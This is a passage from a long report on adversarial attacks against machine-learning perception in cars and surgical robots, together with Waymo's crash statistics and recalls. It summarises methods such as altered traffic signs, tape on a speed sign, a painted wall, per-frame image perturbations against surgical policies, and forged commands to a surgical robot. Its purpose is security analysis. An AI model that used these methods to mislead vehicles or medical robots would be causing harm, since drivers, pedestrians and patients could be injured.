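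The particular match between a design and a model seems to matter at least as much as memory. Six of the 90 runs on commercial cars succeeded, all in two combinations. If each run had been an independent draw at 12.6%, the average hiding measure on the six research detectors, about 11 would have succeeded, spread over many combinations.

Wang and colleagues suggest memory only as one factor that might be important, and say they can't tell why Car 2 was so easy to fool. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms, or that slow development cycles may have left an older model in the car. A stored map can't have helped any of the cars, because no map includes a temporary sign on a car-park roof.

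### What three runs can establish

By the zero-failure bound, an attack that fails in all three trials could still work up to 63% of the time, and one that succeeds in all three could work as little as 37% of the time. The results for any single combination are therefore weak evidence of how often the attack works.

The results are more informative together. An altered sign that worked on half of all passes would give a mixed result in three tests out of four, but none of the 30 combinations did. Under fixed conditions, these attacks seem to work either nearly always or almost never. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument, adding that each run already includes many separate observations of the sign.

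But the conditions hardly varied, and an attack that reliably fails in one kind of light might work in another. The team says three runs with each sign took more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. They know of no indoor site where researchers have solved this problem for driving tests.

Tests that rely on the dashboard are also limited, because a car may detect a sign without displaying it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes a field test in Israel's Negev desert that collected the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network, which can give a fuller record than watching the dashboard.

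### False signs on two commercial cars

If the memory argument is right, appearing attacks should work better than hiding attacks on commercial cars. Wang told UC Irvine (2025), the team's university, that the memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". But in their paper, the team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, and worked out the advantage of appearing attacks from results on research detectors.

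Ma and colleagues, including Wang, later tried the posters described in the previous section on two commercial cars. One poster was meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign and the other for a sign warning of children crossing. The team placed each poster straight ahead of the car or off to the side, drove past ten times in each arrangement, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

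That result differs sharply from 6.67%, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of memory. The speed-limit poster had already fooled a research detector in more than 96% of frames, so it might have worked as well on a car without memory. A fairer test would use a poster that works in a minority of frames, such as the false stop sign at night. Ma and colleagues predict that a car with this memory would accept that sign every time, but they don't report testing it on a commercial car. They also recorded only what the car displayed, and a false 5 km/h limit is much more dangerous if the car slows down for it.

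### Keen Lab, McAfee and the makers' replies

Security companies had been testing Teslas for several years by then. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes how researchers switched on a Tesla's automatic wipers with an image designed to trigger them. They also added markings to a road that made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steer into the oncoming lane. In a third test they steered the car with a wireless gamepad, but this was not an adversarial example because they first had to break into the car's computer.

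The lane test was an early hint that it is easier to make a car detect a false object than to hide a real one. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the researchers first judged that the lane recognition had "good robustness", presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and obscured lines. Because the system accepted imperfect lines, it seems to have been easier to mislead with false ones.

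Tesla replied to each result. It said the wiper image had been on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation no driver would meet. It called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because drivers can override Autopilot and should always be prepared to. It also said it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad result in 2017 and 2018, before the researchers reported it, and had never seen a customer affected by any of this work. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the research as "solid work", The Register (2019) reported.

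In its reply about lanes, Tesla didn't dispute that the markings worked, and the reply wouldn't resolve the problem for a car without a driver. The fixes Tesla listed addressed the break-in, not how the car reads lane markings.

In 2020 the security firm McAfee published a test of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. The cameras read an altered 35 mph sign as 85. In a car with the necessary features, the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85, and the testers braked long before it reached that speed. This went further than the later dashboard tests because the misreading changed the car's speed. But it happened only when the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, and a driver would have had several seconds to notice.

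McAfee's team began with several stickers designed to fool their own sign classifier, then removed them one at a time. The camera still misread the sign when only one small change was left. The careful optimisation was therefore unnecessary, which suggests that the camera had a fairly simple weakness in reading digits.

Mobileye objected that a change like this could also confuse a person and so was not an adversarial attack, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. Under the definition used here, that depends on whether the correct reading of the sign was still 35. McAfee says many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. This favours McAfee's position, but the company didn't measure how people read the sign from a moving car.

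Neither company planned to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem, and a 2020 car with the latest version resisted the attack in what McAfee calls very limited testing. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras. Such improvements protect people who buy new cars, but the older cameras stay in use for as long as the cars last.

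### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla went through the wall at 40 miles an hour, while a Lexus with lidar stopped, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*. The wall was in effect a large hiding attack on a camera. It required no access to a model, and the painted image did not affect the lidar.

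Critics objected that the car didn't seem to have Autopilot on in parts of the video, that Rober had used more than one take, and that Luminar, which supplied the lidar car, had promoted the result, George (2025) noted in an update to *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall*. According to Futurism, one YouTuber claimed that Rober had switched Autopilot off just before the crash and that Luminar was paying him, while others said he should have used Full Self-Driving. Rober posted what he called the raw footage. He told critics that Autopilot had disengaged 17 frames before the impact, that he didn't know why, and that his feet weren't on either pedal, NDTV reported.

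The disengagement matters less than the people arguing about it implied. At 30 frames a second, 17 frames is just over half a second. A car at 40 miles an hour travels about 10 metres in that time, but needs about 20 metres for an emergency stop. If Autopilot was on until then, it had already failed to brake in time. The objection about Full Self-Driving was stronger, and another Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, soon tested it. Carscoops reported that in his runs, a 2022 Model Y with Full Self-Driving failed to detect a similar wall until the car was inches away, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped every time.

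Paul's runs suggest that the weakness was real in some Teslas and that a later system overcame it, at least for that wall. They don't show whether the new computer, the new software or the different vehicle explains the improvement. Neither man published a protocol, and drivers rarely encounter a wall across a road. A similar dispute arose in 2022 over a video in which the Dawn Project, a group campaigning against Tesla's software, drove a Tesla at child-sized dummies. According to Fortune (2022), Tesla's lawyers said the tests misrepresented its technology, citing a claim that Full Self-Driving had never been on. A second-by-second log of which system was in control would settle most such disputes, but outside testers rarely publish one.

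### Robotaxis

No independent team appears to have published a controlled test of adversarial examples on a working robotaxi. The closest thing is a set of videos by Jason Carr, an online video creator in Arizona. In 2024, Waymo cars stopped when he stood near them in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). Carscoops reports that they also stopped when he stood on the pavement, but less consistently at night. Carr thought the cars might be identifying him as a road worker holding a sign, which a car should stop for. The videos show that a Waymo will sometimes stop for a sign that a person would ignore. But the shirt showed an ordinary stop sign, with no pattern designed to fool a model, so the videos don't show how the car would respond to a designed attack.

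Outsiders have also interfered with robotaxis without attacking the cars' perception. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a prankster in San Francisco had exploited the ordering system to send 50 Waymos to the same street.

The main obstacle to testing cars sold to the public is getting access to them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to show how an independent body could test automated cars. They mostly used Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, because it is available to researchers. Autoware passed 6 of 14 driving tests in simulation and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as a human driver. The team says Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so these results can't be assumed to apply to robotaxis. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving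 on their track at the University of Michigan. It passed both tests they gave it, one involving another vehicle and the other a vulnerable road user.

Those tests examined driving behaviour. Liu and colleagues call their simulated traffic "adversarial" because other drivers make dangerous moves, not because anyone has altered a sign. Testers could also put altered signs on the same track. They can buy or rent a Tesla and drive it past a sign 100 times. A Waymo passenger can't choose the car's exact path, clear its memory or read its logs, so a comparable test of a robotaxi would need the operator's help, or a regulator with the power to require it.

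## Bench experiments on surgical robots

No hospital uses a learned policy in routine surgery, so researchers cannot test a product already in use, as they can by renting a car and driving it past an altered sign. They have instead attacked these policies on laboratory benches, using artificial tissue.

### Three attacks on three learned policies

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, describe what they call the first study of adversarial attacks on learned surgical policies. The original paper covered 560 trials on a research version of the da Vinci robot, and the revised paper covers 620.

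In debridement, the removal of dead or infected tissue from a wound, the robot had to pick a piece of foam off a soft surface resembling flesh and drop it into a container. In suturing, it had to push a needle through a raised wound in artificial tissue. An experienced operator demonstrated debridement 80 times and suturing 100 times, and the team trained three kinds of policy on the recordings. ACT predicts a short sequence of movements at once. Diffusion Policy starts from random movements and refines them in steps. π0 is a much larger model that its developers had already trained on data from many other robots.

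The attacker changes each camera image before it reaches the policy. Jin's team compared three ways of calculating the change, all of which require the policy's internal parameters.

In the simplest attack, the attacker also has the training recordings and uses them to calculate one fixed pattern before the operation. Adding that pattern to an image takes about 0.1 milliseconds because it requires no further calculation.

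An attacker who can see the current image can instead search for the most harmful change to it by following the policy's gradient over many small steps. This search took 84 to 111 milliseconds per image against ACT and between three and just over five seconds against the other two policies. A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers an image every 33 milliseconds, so the search would be too slow for live video even against ACT.

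The third method avoids the delay by training a second network, a generator, to produce the changes. Training the generator requires the parameters and the recordings. During the operation, it produces a change for each image in 3.6 to 19.7 milliseconds. The researchers allowed these changes to be larger than those from the other methods but trained the generator to make them resemble ordinary shifts in brightness or contrast.

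Each attack came in two forms, one meant to disrupt the task in any way and one meant to steer the arm in a chosen direction. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0, in that order.

| Condition | Debridement | Suturing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 / 9 / 7 | 6 / 7 / 5 |
| Random noise | 9 / 8 / 6 | 5 / 7 / 5 |
| Fixed pattern, to disrupt | 6 / 5 / 0 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
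| Search, to disrupt | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Generator, to disrupt | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Fixed pattern, to steer | 8 / 5 / 3 | 0 / 3 / 1 |
| Search, to steer | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Generator, to steer | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

The policies completed 43 of 60 trials without an attack (72%), 40 of 60 with random noise (67%) and 40 of 360 under attack (11%). The 61% fall that Jin and colleagues report is in percentage points, from 72% to 11%. Relative to the original success rate, the fall was about 85%.

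ACT and π0 tended to fail early, when the gripper overshot its target by a wide margin. Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at a poor angle, which sometimes snapped it.

With ten trials per condition, a drop from nine successes to none is hard to explain by chance. The drop from nine to six with the fixed pattern on ACT could be due to chance, since a gap at least that wide would occur by chance alone about 30% of the time. Even without an attack, the policies failed in four of every ten suturing trials, so they were far from ready for patients.

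Random noise is a fair comparison for the fixed pattern and the search, because all three altered the images by about the same amount. It is a poorer comparison for the generator, which could alter them much more. On a scale where 1 means two images are identical, images with random noise scored at least 0.94, while images the generator altered to disrupt a task scored as low as 0.68. An ordinary brightness shift that changed the images as much might also have made the policies fail, but Jin and colleagues report no test of this.

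### Ruining a task and choosing the injury

The steering attacks spoiled the task nearly as often as the disruptive ones, but they rarely moved the arm where the attacker wanted. The team measured how far each attack shifted the targeted joint in the chosen direction, as a percentage of the joint's normal movement. The fixed pattern never shifted the joint by more than 0.7%. The search produced shifts from −1.1% to 0.8%, where a negative value means the joint moved the wrong way. The generator produced shifts of 1.9% to 4.6% in debridement but only 0.2% to 0.7% in suturing, probably because the artificial tissue resisted the needle.

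Jin and colleagues argue that small shifts can add up. Suppose a wrist joint turns back and forth through a total of 200 degrees during a task and should end where it started. If each movement added an error of 4.6% of its size, always in the same direction, the joint would end about 9 degrees off. But a policy that detects the drift may correct it, so the total could be smaller.

In the videos that Jin and colleagues posted with the original version, captions describe steering by the fixed pattern as "Ineffective" and by the search as "Slow and ineffective". When the generator steers the robot, the robot drags a fragment across the wound, throws one onto it, or pushes the needle too deep. These movements would be dangerous in a patient, though a selection of videos can't show how often they happen.

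On this evidence, an attacker could make a policy fail almost whenever they wanted but could not reliably control which injury resulted. This may not make the patient much safer, because a gripper that overshoots at random can also tear tissue.

### How long people took to notice

For the revised version, nine students from the same laboratory who had not worked on the project watched recordings of debridement under disruptive attack and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They took an average of 6.3 seconds to respond with the fixed pattern, 5.2 with the generator and 1.8 with the search, which was easier to notice because it slowed the video. The gripper strayed from its normal path by an average of 12 millimetres under both the fixed pattern and the search, and 43 under the generator.

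With the two faster attacks, the students usually pressed the key after the gripper had drifted off the board or missed its grasp, so they were noticing the robot's mistake rather than the altered picture. Jin and colleagues call this experiment informal. The students knew to look for trouble, so a surgeon three hours into an operation might be slower to react. But an experienced surgeon might also spot an odd movement sooner than a student.

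The team also tested how much the attacks depend on inside knowledge. Changes from a generator trained on ACT also disrupted π0, but the fixed pattern transferred poorly. Neither attack transferred well from debridement to suturing. Both policies had learned suturing from the same recordings, so an attacker who had never seen the training data would probably find it harder to transfer an attack between them.

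Two standard defences helped only partly. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised ACT's success from six trials in ten to eight under the fixed pattern, and from none to three under the search. It did not help against the generator, whose changes are broad. Training on attacked images reduced ACT's success when there was no attack from nine trials in ten to three.

### Hijacking the link between surgeon and robot

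All these changes were digital, and the revised paper places the attacker on the network between the patient and a distant surgeon. Years earlier, researchers had demonstrated attacks from that position that required no knowledge of machine learning.

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked the Raven II, a research robot that an operator controls from a console (*To Make a Robot Secure*, 2015). Engineering students used the robot to move rubber blocks around a pegboard while the team interfered with the messages between console and robot. Random delays made the task take about five times as long on average for the three people whose times the paper gives. When the team altered the commands, even swapping the two arms completely, students adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds and finished the task, though combined changes made them drop blocks or stop the robot.

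Hijacking left the operator no chance to adapt. The robot accepted commands from any source and followed whichever appeared newest, so an attacker could take control from the console with a forged message. A safety feature also halted the robot if a command would move its arms too fast or too far. By sending such a command repeatedly, attackers could keep the robot from restarting and make the operation impossible.

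Bonaci's team found that encrypting the traffic took only about three megabytes of extra memory and put no noticeable load on the processor. They doubted that a robot could encrypt its whole video feed quickly enough, and recommended that it at least check the origin of every message. The doubt about video is now outdated, since ordinary video calls encrypt pictures as they send them.

The same protection would stop an outsider from altering the images in transit, which is the attack Jin and colleagues assume. It would not stop someone who had broken into the computer at either end. That person might be able to command the arms directly, but might still prefer to alter the images because the injury would then look like the policy's mistake.

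Surgeons now operate on patients over long-distance links. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient at a hospital 35 miles away, the first such operation between two American hospitals. It was part of a study that had already included nearly a dozen procedures between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, which are more than 7,000 miles apart. The surgeon controlled the instruments in the Florida operation, so there was no learned policy that an altered image could mislead.

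### Physical attacks in an operating room

Nobody in these experiments altered the scene itself. Jin's policies used a fixed camera outside the artificial tissue, while keyhole surgery uses an endoscope, a thin viewing tube that moves around inside the body and carries its own light. Its view includes tissue, blood, instruments and small supplies such as needles and swabs. A stranger can't put a poster in this scene the way they could beside a road.

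A physical attacker would therefore have to tamper with an instrument, a supply, the lens or the light source before the operation, so the attacker would probably be a member of staff or someone in the supply chain. The tampering would have to survive cleaning and work at very close range, on something that turns constantly and may be covered in blood. Designing a pattern to work across many simulated views, as with road signs, might help, but covering such a wide range of views would probably make the pattern conspicuous.

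Researchers have attacked general-purpose robots with visible patches and patterned objects. Jin and colleagues exclude such attacks because a supervising surgeon would see them. That reasoning may be flawed, since a surgeon could mistake a strange mark on an instrument for the manufacturer's label, but the surgeon could also ask for another instrument.

The generator's changes look like shifts in lighting, but a lamp probably could not reproduce them. The generator calculates a new change for every image and adds it pixel by pixel, whereas a lamp brightens a whole area and its light falls differently on every surface. Domeke and colleagues disrupted cameras with pulses of ordinary light, but to do this inside the body, an attacker would need control of the endoscope's own lamp.

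A tampered instrument in an operating room also affects only one patient at a time, whereas the altered road sign in the earlier example gave the attacker 100 chances a day. Tampering with a whole batch at the factory would affect more patients, but it would also leave many tampered instruments for investigators to find.

Open surgery offers more opportunities for attack because cameras may look down on the patient from outside. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained the same three kinds of policy, and a fourth, to grasp the loose thread while a surgeon sews. They recorded every demonstration against a blue surgical drape. When they removed the drape and exposed the table and clutter around the artificial skin, ACT's success rate fell from 50% to 10% and Diffusion Policy's from 65% to 10%, in 20 trials each, though nobody had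 designed the clutter to fool them. Success fell less for models with broad earlier training, such as π0.

### Smoke, blood and poor light

Endoscope images can deteriorate without an attack. Instruments that cut or seal tissue with energy produce smoke, which *RGA-Net* (2026) describes as a persistent cause of poor images. The paper presents a network for removing the smoke from the image. Blood also covers instruments, and the light changes as the endoscope moves.

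To measure the effect, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, organised a competition using a da Vinci research robot. An operator moved the instruments in front of animal tissue while the robot recorded the movements. The robot then repeated them exactly while the team added artificial fog or fake blood, dimmed the camera's light or changed the background tissue. Because everything else stayed the same, any fall in accuracy came from the change in conditions.

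The competitors' models had to mark which parts of each picture belonged to an instrument. If A is the area the model marks and B the area the instrument really covers, the main score is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The competitors could train only on clear pictures. The table compares the overall winner with U-Net, a standard network for this job, trained with and without routine variations in colour, contrast and angle.

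| Condition | U-Net | U-Net with varied training | Winning team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Different tissue | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Smoke | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Blood | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Low light | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

U-Net mistook pale smoke for metal and missed instruments under blood. Another network's score fell from 0.84 on clear pictures to 0.03 in low light. The winner recovered most of the loss, but the organisers had announced the kinds of corruption in advance. Five teams that trained with simulated smoke averaged 0.94 on the smoky pictures. Two teams that had not prepared for smoke averaged 0.85, although they did about as well as the others on clear pictures. The results are therefore weak evidence of how models would handle an unexpected problem, such as glare from wet tissue, which the competition did not include. The test set also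 came from only three recordings, and no robot acted on the models' output, so these are component-level results.

Ordinary changes in colour and light also affect models that identify the stage of an operation. In *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one such model was right in 92.2% of frames on normal videos, 76.4% on videos with altered hue, brightness and contrast, and 8.9% on videos of a robot practising on pig tissue. A second version, which first reduced each frame to object outlines and depth, scored slightly lower on normal videos (85.5%) but higher on the altered videos (80.3%) and the pig tissue videos (99.8%).

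A robot can sometimes complete its task despite a poor camera image. In *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a system that steers a flexible endoscope through the airways using only its camera and a scan made beforehand. They smeared the lens with glycerol and sent the robot along five routes through an artificial lung. It completed four, but needed about 419 movements on average instead of 270 because it hesitated and backtracked. In lungs taken from pigs, a dirty lens or a mass of bubbles sometimes stopped it. Unlike a model tested on single images, the robot could keep looking until it got a usable view.

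Natural disturbances also matter more because they are much more common. If smoke made a policy fail in one operation in 100, and an attacker targeted one in a million and always succeeded, smoke would cause 10,000 times as many failures. These rates are invented, but a policy that can't operate reliably in smoke is unfit for surgery even if no one attacks it.

### How surgery differs from driving

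Hospitals control who enters an operating room, whereas anyone can stand beside a road. Bonaci and colleagues focused on the network partly because they expected physical access to the console and robot to be "strictly monitored". They did not test this assumption, and the people allowed into an operating room include those who could tamper most easily. Still, a hospital usually knows who was in the room, unlike a city, which does not know who walked past a stop sign.

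Surgeons may supervise a robot more closely than drivers supervise a car, but they may also have a worse view. The driver of a Level 2 car can look through the windscreen and see a stop sign that the camera has missed. A surgeon at a console sees the inside of the patient through an endoscope, and a learned policy may well use the same video. If somebody has altered it, the surgeon has no second view to compare it with. The students in Jin's experiment could still see the gripper move off course, because the attacks changed the picture too little to hide it. If a clean copy of the video reached the surgeon by a separate route, the surgeon could still see the real scene, and software could compare that copy with the policy's input.

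The students needed 1.8 seconds to notice the most obvious attack and 6.3 seconds to notice the least obvious. A car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 88 metres in 6.3 seconds. A surgical gripper moves far less in that time, but 12 millimetres can be the distance between a tumour and an artery. Designers can slow a surgical robot down, whereas a car in traffic can't pause for three seconds between movements. Wu and colleagues built a three-second safety window into each mechanical step of their airway robot, which made it slower than an expert. Three seconds would have been enough for the average student to catch the search attack, but not the other two.

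Stopping is often the safest response for a car that has lost track of its surroundings, though it risks a collision from behind and can strand passengers in a dangerous place. A surgical robot that freezes stops cutting, but the patient may be bleeding, or the needle may be halfway through a vessel, and the tissue keeps moving as the patient breathes. Someone then has to take over, which may take a minute or two if the surgeon is in the same room and the team has prepared for it. In remote surgery, the surgeon at the console can't finish by hand, so an attacker who could only trigger the emergency stop might still do serious harm. During the Florida operation, a second qualified surgeon stood by in the room with the patient.

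## Records of vehicles and medical devices in use

Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to count their crashes instead of predicting them. Hospitals have used surgical devices with machine-learning software for several years, but nobody publishes how many operations involve them, so their safety record is much harder to interpret.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

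By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its website, Waymo compares the number of crashes these cars had with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

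| Outcome of the crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The expected number of crashes is a human crash rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage. For crashes causing any injury, the human rate is 3.77 per million miles, which gives about 1,023 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo counts all its own crashes, regardless of who caused them. The gap between actual and expected crashes is widest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

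Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that human drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries include no such adjustment.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published it in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the total was 56.7 million miles. Outsiders can check the crash counts against federal reports, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

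### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when those cars drove about 50 million miles and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas.

The hard part was deciding what counts as a crash, because federal rules at the time made operators report almost any contact, including scrapes that ordinary drivers would not mention. The researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. If at least two of the three researchers did not agree, all three discussed the incident. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as crashes, including 39 they had marked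 only as "maybe". That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The comparison depends heavily on those judgements. If all 372 incidents counted, Waymo's rate would be about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly rejected about 139 crashes that warranted police involvement, or 45% of the incidents they rejected. Across all the companies in the study, the reports mentioned police involvement in only 16% of rejected incidents, so an error that large seems unlikely.

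The average also combines cities with very different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on three collisions, far too few to tell whether the rates really differ.

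In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes impaired drivers.

### What the comparisons leave out

The choice of human baseline matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Without its adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to about 4.56, still more than three times Teoh and colleagues' figure. In Phoenix, removing the adjustment lowers Waymo's figure from 1.95 to 1.33, the same as Teoh and colleagues' figure.

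Teoh and colleagues calculated their baseline from the whole urbanised area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Dense streets tend to have more crashes per mile, so Waymo's baseline is higher. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer for a taxi fleet, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that choice. Against the lower baseline from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be about 47% lower, though the two figures come from different years.

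Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so those crashes could injure only people outside them. Hubbard reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger. Empty cars don't explain Waymo's lower overall crash rate, or the 93% reduction it reports in crashes that injure pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues accept that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, but note that the extra traffic from empty cars could cancel it out.

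The death rate of driverless cars remains uncertain. The IIHS study found no deaths involving a driverless car, but at the human rate only about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, so the absence of deaths is very weak evidence that driverless cars are safer. Waymo's mileage has nearly reached the 275 million miles without a death used in the RAND calculation, but Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries, and the calculation requires a count of deaths alone.

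Waymo's figures also don't apply to other companies. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because only Waymo published the mileage they needed.

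Both comparisons measure human drivers on ordinary streets and exclude freeways, which is where Waymo had its worst trouble in 2026.

### School buses after the recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that had failed to do so. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason for the investigation.

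Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company attributes the fault to a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software could classify a car that had stopped, or was stopping, for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car forward to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. It had sent a fix to every car between 5 and 17 November.

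The fault was therefore in prediction and planning. Neither a perception model that labelled every bus correctly nor a test that checked only the labels would have prevented it.

At least one later failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. The car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators. The worker, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

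That incident suggests that a human backup doesn't always make a car safer. The car had acted cautiously, and the person overruled it, presumably based on video. Ordinary drivers also set an imperfect standard, since most of the vehicles that broke the law that morning were not Waymo's.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 school bus safety violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing.

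NHTSA is separately investigating a January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica. A child ran into the street from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo taxi hit them. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries.

### Closed lanes and California's freeway bar

Waymo's problems on freeways followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures from the later recall documents.

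| Date in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Car passed ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | – | Waymo installed new software in every driverless car |
| 1 October – 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

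In the summer filing, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

After the November incidents, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department's complaint included an incident in which a car tried to get past a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

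On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet apart from staying off freeways. Waymo said those events had caused no collisions or injuries. The other concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this second problem on 6 November.

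Press reports differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles of the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871, but that figure comes from NHTSA's summer filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to use freeways without a driver. The older figure may have been reused in coverage of the November recalls.

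Supporters of automation argue that engineers can correct a whole fleet after one mistake, and Waymo has twice sent a fix to every car within two weeks. Similar failures recurred both times, though the later ones may have had new causes, as the remote worker's mistake shows, and NHTSA hasn't finished its work. Still, sending out a fix is evidently much easier than knowing whether it will work the next time a car meets a bus or a row of cones.

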